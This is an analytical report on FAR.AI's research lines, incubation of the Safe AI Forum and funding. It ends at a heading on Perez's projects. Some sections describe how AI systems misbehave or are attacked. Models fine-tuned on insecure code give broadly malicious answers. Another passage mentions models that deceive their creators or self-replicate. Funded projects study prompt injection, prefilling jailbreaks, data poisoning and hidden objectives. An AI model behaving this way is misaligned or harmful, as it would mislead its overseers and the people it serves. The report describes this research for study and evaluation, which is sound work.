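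Neural networks are hard to interpret because they usually spread each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) tried to fix this by changing the network itself.

They gave its layers codebooks, which are lists of vectors ("codes") that the network learns during fine-tuning. Where a layer would normally pass on its activations *a*, the network first compares *a* with every code *c* in the list:

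*similarity = (a·c) / (|a|·|c|)*

This number, the cosine similarity, is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The layer then passes on the sum of the *k* most similar codes instead of *a*. Each code is therefore either on or off, and researchers can guess its meaning by collecting the texts that turn it on.

The first test used sequences of two-digit numbers in which only ten numbers could follow any given one. The network had to keep track of 100 numbers with 128 neurons in each layer. Codes that stood for a particular number were right 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When the researchers swapped in the codes for a different number, the network continued the sequence as if it had just read that number.

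Codebooks made this network easier to interpret but less accurate. Only 64% of the steps it generated followed the rules, down from 97% without codebooks, although versions with more active codes came close to the original. In a language model with 410 million parameters, turning on the football codes raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. But codebooks also lowered the model's next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

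Few developers would accept that loss in a product. At about the same time, two other groups published a rival method, the sparse autoencoder, which learns to break a trained model's activations into features without changing the model. FAR.AI does not appear to have published more codebook research, and by 2026 its researchers were using sparse autoencoders.

### Planning in Sokoban

The next line of research began in February 2023 with a small maze experiment, described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. The experiment was meant to find a mesa-optimizer, a network that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that such a goal could differ from the one the network was trained on, but they had no clear example to study.

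FAR.AI found a candidate in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues had trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one move to the next, to play the game. The network solved more levels when it processed the opening position several times before moving.

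That looks like planning, but one reader of *Pacing outside the box*, FAR.AI's summary of its 2024 study, asked whether the network might just be using the extra time to analyze the current position more thoroughly, as a deeper network would.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and confirmed the effect, finding that six extra steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. They then looked for the network's plan using probes like those in FAR.AI's lie detectors. A probe used the activations at each square of the board to predict which way a box would be pushed from there. It correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

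A probe can also find information that a network holds but never uses. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations and watched what the network did. If *h* is the activations and *p* is the probe's weights for some direction, the edited activations are

*h′ = h + (p / |p|²) · max(0, α − h·p)*

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score *h·p* to a chosen level *α*. If the score is 10 and *α* is 30, the edit adds just enough of *p* to bring it to 30. If the score is already above 30, nothing changes.

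The box then went in the chosen direction 49% of the time. The edits seemed to fail mostly when the new move would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. The plan also became longer and more accurate during the extra steps. Together, these results indicate that the network represents its future moves, acts on them and improves them when it has time.

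The network had even learned to gain extra computation time by walking in circles. Early in a level, it often walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. Giving it six extra computation steps before its first move removed about 75% of these early circles. When the team retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, it replaced many of the circles with standing still.

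A network can have a plan without searching, which means comparing several plans and choosing the best. In 2024 the team found no clear sign of search, but had low confidence in that conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the 2025 follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's memory hold the plan. Each channel is a map of the board, and in many of those 59, a high value on a square means that a box should be pushed from there in a particular direction, such as right. Wiping the stored values in the 59 channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

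The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. Walls send a negative signal back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers used this understanding to make the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers do exist. The evidence that this network plans is strong, but it is much less clear that it has a goal anyone should worry about. Its internal values ignore path length, although training penalized every step. This makes little difference in practice, since shorter paths usually connect first and the network follows them anyway. The network is also tiny, with 1.29 million parameters, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of its channels.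 FAR.AI's long-term aim was to detect such goals automatically and correct them. So far people have done most of the detection by hand, and in its slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the team suggests using the network as a test case for automating it.

### Rewards from a sentence

It is hard to write a formula that measures how well a simulated robot is kneeling. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) replaced the formula with a sentence. They used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, which turns both pictures and sentences into vectors. Matching pictures and sentences get vectors that point in similar directions, so the reward is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

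For example, the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" might have the vector (0.6, 0.8). These numbers are invented, and real vectors contain many more of them. A picture of the robot standing might have the vector (1, 0), which gives a reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. A picture of it half crouching might have (0.8, 0.6), which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Training therefore pushes the robot toward crouching, and then toward whatever pose CLIP matches most closely to the sentence. The researchers could also add a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and give less weight to anything in the picture unrelated to the difference between the two sentences.

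The robot learned five of eight poses perfectly, including kneeling and the splits. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One author judged the videos and counted a run as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The results depended heavily on realistic colors and on the size of CLIP. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest version and failed completely with three smaller ones. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore expected the method to improve as models grew.

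Two months later, another group discussed the method in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023). By 2026 researchers were testing image-and-text models as judges of real robots. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models in *RoboReward* and found that none did well across all tasks. Two fairly small models they trained specifically to judge robots came first and fourth.

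Larger models have not solved the problem either. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models the same recording of a robot with differently worded versions of the same instruction. In one example, an instruction to pick up a radish and then put it in a bowl got the opposite score from an instruction to put the radish in the bowl after picking it up. With the most distant rewordings, some general-purpose models gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score more than half the time. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters contradicted itself more often than one with 32 billion. The two RoboReward models contradicted themselves in at most 11% of cases. The tested models give a score from 1 to 5 instead of comparing vectors as CLIP does, so the results don't apply directly to CLIP, but they are a reason to doubt that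 larger models alone will make such rewards reliable.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. For the models they could download, they used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little computing power because it keeps the model's own parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. A number called the rank limits how complicated a change the add-on can make.

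A reading group at FAR.AI's office suspected that this limit was the cause. They thought the model might already contain something like a malicious character, and that an add-on too simple to teach the skill of writing insecure code might strengthen that character instead. If so, misalignment should peak at an intermediate rank, because a very low rank would change little and a very high rank would teach the skill itself.

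*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) reports a test of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50, but only about 2% of answers were misaligned, two questions produced most of the effect, and misalignment was still present at the highest ranks. For ranks above 192, the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which may have affected the comparison.

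They lacked the memory to try ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such limit. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports emergent misalignment both with ordinary fine-tuning and with an add-on of rank 1, the lowest possible. The effect therefore requires neither the limit nor a rank above 1. Those experiments used harmful training data other than insecure code, so the peak may be real for insecure code, but the hypothesis does not explain emergent misalignment in general.

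### Tracing behavior to training data

A developer whose model behaves badly would like to know which training examples are responsible. An influence function estimates how a behavior *φ* would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

*influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L*

Here *L* is the model's error on the example. The gradients *∇φ* and *∇L* describe how the behavior and the error change as each model parameter changes, and *H* accounts for how the parameters interact. Researchers usually base *φ* on a single answer, so the method tends to pick out examples that merely share its wording.

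*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far the model's activations point in a direction that represents a general trait, such as "evil". In one case, a model gave violent advice about revenge, with asides about identity checks and speech laws. The standard method traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence traced it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

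Concept Influence and the standard method both take nearly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. Approximations that leave out *H* and the gradients of the parameters are faster. The simplest, called the vector filter, measures how far each example's activations point in the "evil" direction. It takes 57 seconds, 20.4 times as fast as the standard method. A middle option, taken from earlier research on "persona vectors", also subtracts the activations for the answer the model would have given anyway. It takes 142 seconds.

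To compare the methods, the researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, removed the examples that each method ranked worst, and trained again. Concept Influence did best throughout. The quick methods also did well on bad medical advice and extreme opinions, where the harmful examples resemble the behavior they cause. On incorrect math solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, presumably because math errors do not resemble the behavior they cause.

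In a test with real conversations, a model trained on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them. The model trained on all the conversations scored only 2.3 out of 100 for "evil", so there was little harm to remove, and filtering lowered the score to 0.8. The filter looks useful as a quick first check, but it works best when a developer already knows what the harmful data look like, and surprising cases still need the slow method.

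### What became of the bets

The Sokoban research is the best example of the 2023 plan working. A minor maze experiment led to a detailed account of how a network plans, which Taufeeque and colleagues presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. FAR.AI appears to have dropped its work on codebooks, and the insecure-code study remained short. Concept Influence is too recent to judge.

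Breadth has had some clear benefits. A small study can settle whether an idea deserves more work, and FAR.AI was probably right to give up codebooks when a better tool arrived. Betley's team had listed the effect of LoRA's rank as an open question in *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, and FAR.AI could test it quickly because it was not committed to a single agenda. People and methods also moved between projects. Taufeeque went from codebooks to Sokoban, and Cundy worked on Sokoban before leading the first lie-detector study. The Sokoban and lie-detector projects both relied on probes, as did Concept Influence.

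The case against these projects is that few of them grew, and FAR.AI can claim only part of the credit for the one that outsiders adopted most. David Lindner of ETH Zurich led that project, which derived rewards from sentences. Ethan Perez, one of FAR's original leaders, proposed it but was at Anthropic by the time it was published, and Rocamonde was the only author listed under FAR.AI. Other teams were already working on similar ideas, so robotics researchers might well have arrived at the method without this paper.

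Rocamonde and colleagues suggested that future work should test whether their rewards hold up when a system trains hard to maximize them, but FAR.AI does not appear to have run the test. It would have been an obvious way to connect two of FAR.AI's research lines, since Gleave had raised the same problem about AI judges seven months earlier, and that problem was the main reason FAR.AI studied robustness.

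## How FAR.AI incubates projects and hosts researchers

FAR.AI began by lending staff to other people's projects. It has since hired researchers to pursue their own agendas in-house, acted as the legal home of a project that organizes meetings of scientists, and opened a shared office. Only some of these arrangements are incubation in the sense of supporting a project until it can run on its own.

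| Arrangement | What the project brings | What FAR.AI supplies | How it usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending staff | A research agenda and someone to lead it | Engineers, communications staff and their management | The agenda gets more staff, or FAR.AI stops helping |
| Hiring a research lead | A research agenda | Salary, colleagues, computing and communications | The agenda becomes a FAR.AI program, or FAR.AI drops it |
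| Fiscal sponsorship | Leaders, a plan and contacts | Legal status, administration and advice | The project becomes a separate nonprofit, or it closes |
| Shared office | People already at work, and usually dues | Desks, meals, seminars and company | The member moves out |

### From lending engineers to hiring researchers

The lending model is older than FAR.AI's official founding date. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted $425,800 for Ethan Perez's plan to hire and supervise four engineers for projects on misalignment in language models. Open Philanthropy lists the recipient as the Fund for Alignment Research, but Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists it as the Language Model Safety Fund. Perez's project presumably became part of FAR when he and the other three leaders launched it in 2022. A later grant gave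 his projects another $463,693 over 18 months.

Perez therefore had his own money for engineers. FAR used its general funds to help other researchers, and planned to charge heavy users the cost of the service later. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* suggests that these users could pay from an existing grant or that FAR could help them raise a new one. Charging would have been a good test of demand, because a researcher who spends scarce grant money on a borrowed engineer must think the engineer is worth it. FAR.AI does not appear to have published the results of its trial collaborations or said whether anyone ever paid.

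By December 2023 FAR.AI did most of its research in-house. *What's New at FAR.AI* explains that the organization wanted to help develop more outside research agendas, but its researchers and engineers had too little time. It had only five technical staff, and a team that small could never have supported much of the long tail of neglected ideas the founders had in mind. The same update presents the shared office as another way of supporting outside organizations. FAR.AI had also built a computing cluster, codenamed flamingo, for its own staff and partner organizations.

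Another weakness of lending is that the leader of an agenda can leave, as Perez did, moving to Anthropic while FAR was still young. An organization that employs both the leader and the engineers can plan further ahead, though it loses researchers who want help but would rather keep their university posts.

FAR.AI now divides its research staff into several research pods and an engineering pod, according to the job notice *Head of Engineering (Research)*. Another notice from 2026, *Research Lead*, describes an open track called "Bring Your Own Agenda" for senior researchers whose ideas don't fit the existing pods. A research lead sets the direction of a line of work and runs it from start to finish. The open track is the closest thing FAR.AI now offers to the 2022 service, but researchers have to join FAR.AI to use it.

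### How fiscal sponsorship works

In the United States, donors can generally deduct gifts only to organizations with charitable status, known as 501(c)(3) status after a section of the tax code. Many foundations prefer to give to such organizations. A new project may wait months for this status, and it also needs a board, a bank account, bookkeeping and insurance. Fiscal sponsorship lets it start work sooner.

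A donor gives money to an existing charity and names the project it is for. The charity sets the money aside, pays the project's bills and reports on the spending, often for a percentage of the project's income. In the fullest form of sponsorship, the project is legally part of the charity, which employs its staff. In a looser form, the project is a separate organization that receives grants from the charity. In either case, the charity has to make sure the money serves charitable purposes, so it must keep the final say over how the project uses it.

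FAR.AI itself began as a sponsored project of the Players Philanthropy Fund. *Operations Manager* lists sending invoices to the sponsor as one of the job's duties, and explains that FAR could not hire anyone directly under its sponsorship agreement, so even the full-time operations manager would be a contractor until FAR became independent. FAR could pay contractors abroad but could not offer them visas, probably for the same reason.

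The project depends on another organization's decisions and finances. If the sponsor runs out of money or falls out with the project's leaders, the project may lose access to funds it raised itself. The sponsor may have to answer for the project's contracts, debts and misconduct, including those it knew little about. Lobbying by a project inside the sponsoring charity also counts toward the charity's legal limit. The sponsor can reduce these risks by supervising the project closely, but that takes staff time and gives the project less freedom.

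### The Safe AI Forum

The clearest example of a project FAR.AI has incubated is the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At these meetings, scientists from China, the West and elsewhere discuss extreme risks from AI and sign a joint statement. The founding conveners were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

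FAR.AI organized the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Its partners were the Ditchley Foundation and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). FAR.AI developed the event with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, and *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* reports that the two then founded SAIF. FAR.AI thus helped create the project rather than taking in an existing one.

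The founders brought skills that technical research groups usually lack. Heide had studied Chinese AI and technology policy at several research organizations, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*. McGurk had led a team at Meta that worked on data transparency and academic partnerships, according to his profile, *Conor McGurk*. Lilian Hughes, who became head of events, had produced events for the Alan Turing Institute in London. FAR.AI supplied the legal home and what it calls institutional and strategic expertise. It also had a small operations team already producing events.

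The Ditchley statement came out just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) notes. It called on governments and developers to coordinate AI safety research and regulation. The two dialogues that SAIF ran as a FAR.AI project were more specific.

Twenty-four experts signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 proposing five "red lines" for AI, which *AI Safety in China #13* summarizes. They wanted to rule out AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or deceive their creators. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to FAR.AI's own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

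The meeting in Venice that September was about how to enforce those lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes three proposals:

- National AI safety authorities would agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to emergencies.
- Developers of models above a set level of capability would have to make a convincing case, open to independent audit, that the models were safe before releasing them.
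- Governments and philanthropists around the world would pay for research on how countries can check safety claims made by developers and by each other.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting, suggests making market access depend on meeting global standards. The New York Times covered the meeting in an article reposted by Portside's *Sunday Science*. In it, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who took part, said that nobody would know whom to call if a model began improving itself.

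It is harder to tell whether the statements changed any policy. Zhang said after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used them as a reference when writing regulations. But he is one of the conveners, and FAR.AI's account of his remarks doesn't include a specific example. Getting Chinese and Western scientists to sign the same detailed text during a technological rivalry is an achievement, but a much smaller one than getting their governments to act on it.

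The dialogues also show why sponsorship can be risky. While SAIF was a FAR.AI project, FAR.AI, a small American charity, was responsible for meetings with senior Chinese officials about a technology the two countries were competing over. A political dispute over those meetings could have damaged FAR.AI's other work, including its work for Western governments. SAIF's independence made its diplomacy more separate from FAR.AI's model testing.

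### How the Safe AI Forum became independent

FAR.AI announced on May 1, 2025, that SAIF had become a separate nonprofit. FAR.AI describes the sponsorship as temporary from the start in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). SAIF first obtained charitable status, and the two teams then moved its activities to the new organization. This gradual transfer may explain why another FAR.AI page dates the separation to the second half of 2024, while SCAI's late April profile, *Fynn Heide* (2025), still describes SAIF as fiscally sponsored by FAR.AI.

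SAIF has continued the dialogues, holding its first after the separation in July 2025 alongside the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, was about AI-enabled attacks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the participants' warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. SAIF has also expanded into research, workshops and advice to other nonprofits, according to Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*.

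SAIF has also raised money under its own name. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. The foundation was not among the principal supporters that FAR.AI named in January 2026, so SAIF seems to have found at least one major donor of its own. But it has also relied on FAR.AI's main funder, Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* lists two Open Philanthropy grants totaling $1,167,513.

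Gleave sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity. His seat gives SAIF advice from someone who knows its history, and it keeps SAIF connected to FAR.AI even when their interests differ. Still, SAIF has run two dialogues and found a new donor since leaving FAR.AI, which is good evidence that it can operate without its former sponsor.

### FAR.Labs

FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, its shared office in downtown Berkeley, in March 2023. Members must work on AI safety or a related area, which can include policy, advocacy and fundraising as well as technical research. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* reported about 30 members in October 2023 and a target of 40 to 50. The office reached the low end of that target, about 40 members, by December 2023 and had "over 40" in autumn 2025, according to the job notice *Co-working Space Manager*.

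Members have desks, meeting rooms, and catered lunch and dinner every day. FAR.AI also holds a weekly seminar there. Speakers in autumn 2025 included Marius Hobbhahn, on whether training can stop models from scheming, and Jacob Hilton, on estimating very low probabilities, according to *FAR Seminar*.

Visitors can use the office free for up to four weeks. FAR.AI prices longer memberships to cover operating costs, according to *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI*. In 2023 the office broke even or ran at a slight loss. The plan was for members' dues to pay the everyday costs while grants paid for visitors, workshops and training.

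The grants are large for an office of this size. Good Ventures lists $1.7 million over three years from Open Philanthropy to support FAR.Labs, which is about $567,000 a year, or roughly $14,000 for each of 40 members. With this funding, dues alone don't show what the whole service costs or whether members would pay for all of it. The grant doesn't prove that FAR.AI subsidizes the desks, though, because some of it presumably pays for visitors and events.

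In late 2023 FAR.Labs drew most of its members from four anchor organizations. Besides FAR.AI itself, it hosted AI Impacts, which studies the likely course and effects of AI, and MATS, which trains new safety researchers. By October 2026 the members included the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds tools for forecasting and estimation. AI Impacts, MATS and QURI all existed before FAR.Labs opened, so FAR.AI gave them a place to work but did not incubate them as it did SAIF.

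A shared office could still help new projects if people meet there and start working together. For example, FAR.AI's study of insecure code began in a reading group at its office. But this is only one case, and it became FAR.AI's own project. FAR.AI does not appear to have published a list of collaborations or new organizations that began at FAR.Labs.

Researchers in Berkeley can also work at Constellation, a nearby research center that hosts more than 100 researchers and experts. Its Visiting Fellowship covers housing, travel and meals but pays no stipend. FAR.Labs, by contrast, lets visitors come for a few weeks without joining a fellowship. For an established organization, however, FAR.Labs may be only modestly better than the next-best office.

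### The planned fellowship

In January 2026 FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would set up fellowships and internships for more than 20 people a year. Fellows would receive mentorship, research opportunities and a route into the field. FAR.AI's *News* page lists no launch of the program through September 2026.

The fellowship would revive the 2022 aim of bringing newcomers into the field, but staff time would again be short. FAR.AI had 15 researchers when it announced the program, fewer than the number of fellows it wanted to mentor each year. It planned to have more than 30 within a year, which would make the fellowship much more manageable, although the new hires would also need supervision.

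### How much one spin-out proves

SAIF is the only spin-out listed on FAR.AI's news page. The page mentions no failed sponsored projects, but nonprofits rarely announce their failures. FAR.AI also worked with Sage Futures on AI Digest, a website that explains the progress of language models to non-specialists. FAR.AI does not describe this collaboration as a sponsored project.

Nobody can work out FAR.AI's success rate at incubating projects without knowing how many it has tried to incubate. Even if SAIF was the only one, a single success is weak evidence about the next attempt, since an incubator whose projects fail nine times out of ten still has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding with its first.

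SAIF also had unusual advantages, including conveners famous enough to attract other leading scientists and support from CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation for the first meeting. Another charity could probably have provided the legal status. FAR.AI's more distinctive contribution was organizing the first dialogue and working with the two people who later founded SAIF. Without that, the project might plausibly have started later or not at all.

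The bigger problem is that SAIF organizes diplomacy among scientists, while FAR.AI originally set out to incubate technical research agendas. FAR.AI's successful technical agendas, such as robustness, belonged to its leaders or staff and stayed in-house. That work is useful, but most research institutes develop their own ideas without calling themselves incubators.

The 2023 label was therefore too broad. FAR.AI has shown that it can help start an organization, host it for over a year and spin it off in working order, but not that it can do the same for an outside research agenda. It also seems to have stopped presenting incubation as central to its work, since the operating model in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* doesn't mention it.

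## Where the money comes from and which outside research it funds

FAR.AI depends mainly on donations, and most of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's grants help pay for the shared office, the conferences and the planned growth in research staff. They also include $12 million for FAR.AI to pass on to researchers elsewhere.

### Grants from Coefficient Giving

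The table lists the main grants since FAR.AI became a separate nonprofit.

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $625,000 | Not stated | General support |
| 2023 | $166,500 | One event | A two-day Alignment Workshop |
| January 2024 | $645,750 | Not stated | Research projects with Ethan Perez as mentor |
| April 2024 | $1.8 million | Two years | Events and outreach |
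| April 2024 | $2.16 million | Three years | General support |
| 2024 | $1.7 million | Three years | FAR.Labs, the shared office |
| June 2024 | $12 million | Not stated | Grants to outside researchers |
| July 2024 | $680,000 | Not stated | More projects with Perez as mentor |
| April 2025 | $6.65 million | Not stated | Events |
| September 2025 | $28.675 million | Three years | Research staff, fellowships and a governance team |

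Open Philanthropy's own pages, *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* and *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, confirm several of the smaller grants, including the $1.8 million for events. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* confirms the $2.16 million grant. For the two largest grants, Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* and *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduce the funder's descriptions. The April 2025 amount is less certain than the rest, because the description of the September grant mentions the April support without giving a figure.

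Good Ventures also lists $2.42 million over two years for communications and another $280,000 for FAR.Labs. The grants total about $58 million, half of it from the September 2025 grant.

Open Philanthropy originally listed the second round of Perez's projects at $2.4 million, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* gives $680,000 for what appears to be the same grant, with a note that the amount changed in September 2025. Neither listing gives a reason for the change.

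### One funder's share of the 2025 money

In January 2026 FAR.AI announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. It named five principal supporters:

- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University
- the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and several philanthropists pay for

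FAR.AI did not say how much each funder had given. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it argued that having several funders would protect its independence and help it withstand changes in the funding environment.

Coefficient Giving's September grant alone was $28.675 million, or 96% of the total if the total was exactly $30 million. But with its April grant, Coefficient Giving committed about $35.3 million in 2025, so either the true total was well above $30 million or FAR.AI did not count everything. Its exact share therefore can't be calculated. Still, for that share to be as low as three quarters, the other funders would have had to commit almost $12 million between them.

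The AI Safety Fund divided a little over $5 million among the 11 projects in FAR.AI's round, an average of about $450,000 each, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Schmidt Sciences supports Gleave through a fellowship, described in *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, to build models with hidden objectives and then develop tools to find and remove them. Schmidt Sciences also contributes to the AI Safety Fund, so the five supporters are not entirely separate.

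The purposes of the grants also suggest that FAR.AI's expansion depends on Coefficient Giving, though it has several funders. FAR.AI said it would use the new money to expand its research team, start a technical governance division, set up fellowships and pay for more events. The governance division is to work with government institutes and think tanks on ways of checking developers' safety claims. Coefficient Giving's September grant covers the research team, the governance division and the fellowships, and its April grant was for events.

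The September grant averages about $9.6 million a year over three years, more than three times what FAR.AI spent in 2023. Its total expenses that year were $2.8 million, according to Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, which draws on tax filings. By 2028, when the grant should run out, FAR.AI may need to replace that yearly funding or lay off staff. It also aims to achieve "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" and get leading developers to adopt safety standards by 2028.

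A three-year grant gives an organization more security than a series of one-year grants from different donors. But when the grant comes up for renewal, a change in a single funder's priorities could undo most of the expansion. Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of these grants, has dropped causes before and surprised the affected groups, although those causes made up less than 5% of its annual giving.

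### What the tax filings show

FAR.AI recorded $8.1 million in revenue in 2023, nearly three times what it spent. The gap may be a matter of timing, because American charities generally record a multi-year grant as revenue when the funder commits to it but spend it over several years.

Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which draws on donors' filings, lists grants totaling $31.5 million from 14 grantmakers between 2022 and 2025. The list doesn't include Coefficient Giving or Open Philanthropy, which recommend grants that other organizations often pay. Those organizations include the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, charities that hold donors' money and pay it out on the donors' advice.

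Some payments can be matched to grants by their amounts. In 2025 the National Philanthropic Trust paid FAR.AI $14,420,253, exactly the sum of the $12 million for regranting and the $2,420,253 for communications. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $625,000 in 2022 equals Open Philanthropy's grant that December. Together with the $1.37 million that Good Ventures paid directly, these payments total $16.4 million, or 52% of the money in the filings.

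Open Philanthropy's true share is probably higher. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid another $10.2 million in 2023 and 2024, and the filings do not show whose money it was. If Open Philanthropy recommended all of it, the share would be 85%. The filings also appear to predate most of the money promised in 2025.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, contributed $2 million. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2024 and later funded the Safe AI Forum as an independent organization, so it may have been supporting the forum before those later grants.

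### How the regranting works

Regranting means passing on a large funder's money as smaller grants. The funder doesn't have to judge each project, and people who know the subject better choose which ones to support. Coefficient Giving's $12 million is for research, study and scientific publications in technical AI safety.

FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts for funding, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate open applications, according to *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI*. It has promised public calls for proposals "soon". It made the same promise in an older version of that text, *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*, which still calls the funder Open Philanthropy, so the promise predates the funder's name change. No public call appears to have opened by early December 2026.

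Nominations save a small organization a lot of reading, and an expert who has worked with someone may know more about them than an application would show. But nominations favor people the experts already know. In 2022, FAR.AI's founders wanted to help neglected ideas and bring new people into the field, and newcomers with neglected ideas are the least likely to know an expert who could nominate them.

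The AI Safety Fund openly requested proposals, received over 100 and chose 11. If FAR.AI received 100 proposals and two reviewers each spent four hours on every proposal, the reviews would take 800 hours, a heavy burden for a team that had 15 researchers at the start of 2026. But hiring outside reviewers at $150 an hour would cost $120,000, or 1% of the regranting money. Unless the terms of the grant rule this out, the lack of capacity is a reason to delay an open call, but not to keep the process closed permanently.

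### The four listed grants

FAR.AI lists four grants, without amounts or dates.

Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley is studying how to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, especially in chess and Go. The project uses weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and ideally outperforms it. The explanations could help people supervise systems whose decisions they cannot judge themselves.

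Wenbo Guo of the University of California, Santa Barbara, is building automated tests of language models' alignment. The tests cover attacks during training, such as poisoned data, and attacks on finished models. Guo plans to use AI agents to write the attacks, which could make testing much faster than with human red-teamers.

Ashwinee Panda of the University of Maryland is working on safety training that is harder to undo. The project deals with jailbreaks, malicious fine-tuning, and prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and the model tends to continue from there instead of refusing.

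Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich has the broadest project. Its four parts include data poisoning (which FAR.AI has studied itself), model stealing and prompt injection. In model stealing, someone reconstructs parts of a private model by sending it many questions. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as text on a web page telling an AI assistant to forward its user's email.

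The last part, consistency checks, can catch mistakes when nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Such checks could help supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, though a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

All four projects are close to FAR.AI's own interests, and three are mainly about attacks and defenses. This selection fits FAR.AI's current aim of drawing outside researchers to its ideas better than its original aim of supporting a wide range of other people's ideas. The projects look worthwhile, but established university researchers can often find money elsewhere, so it is hard to know how much of the work would have happened without FAR.AI.

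It is also unclear how much of the $12 million FAR.AI has given away. At the AI Safety Fund's average grant of about $450,000, the money would pay for roughly 26 grants. FAR.AI lists only four, so either those grants are much larger, the list is incomplete, or much of the money remains unspent.

### Perez's projects

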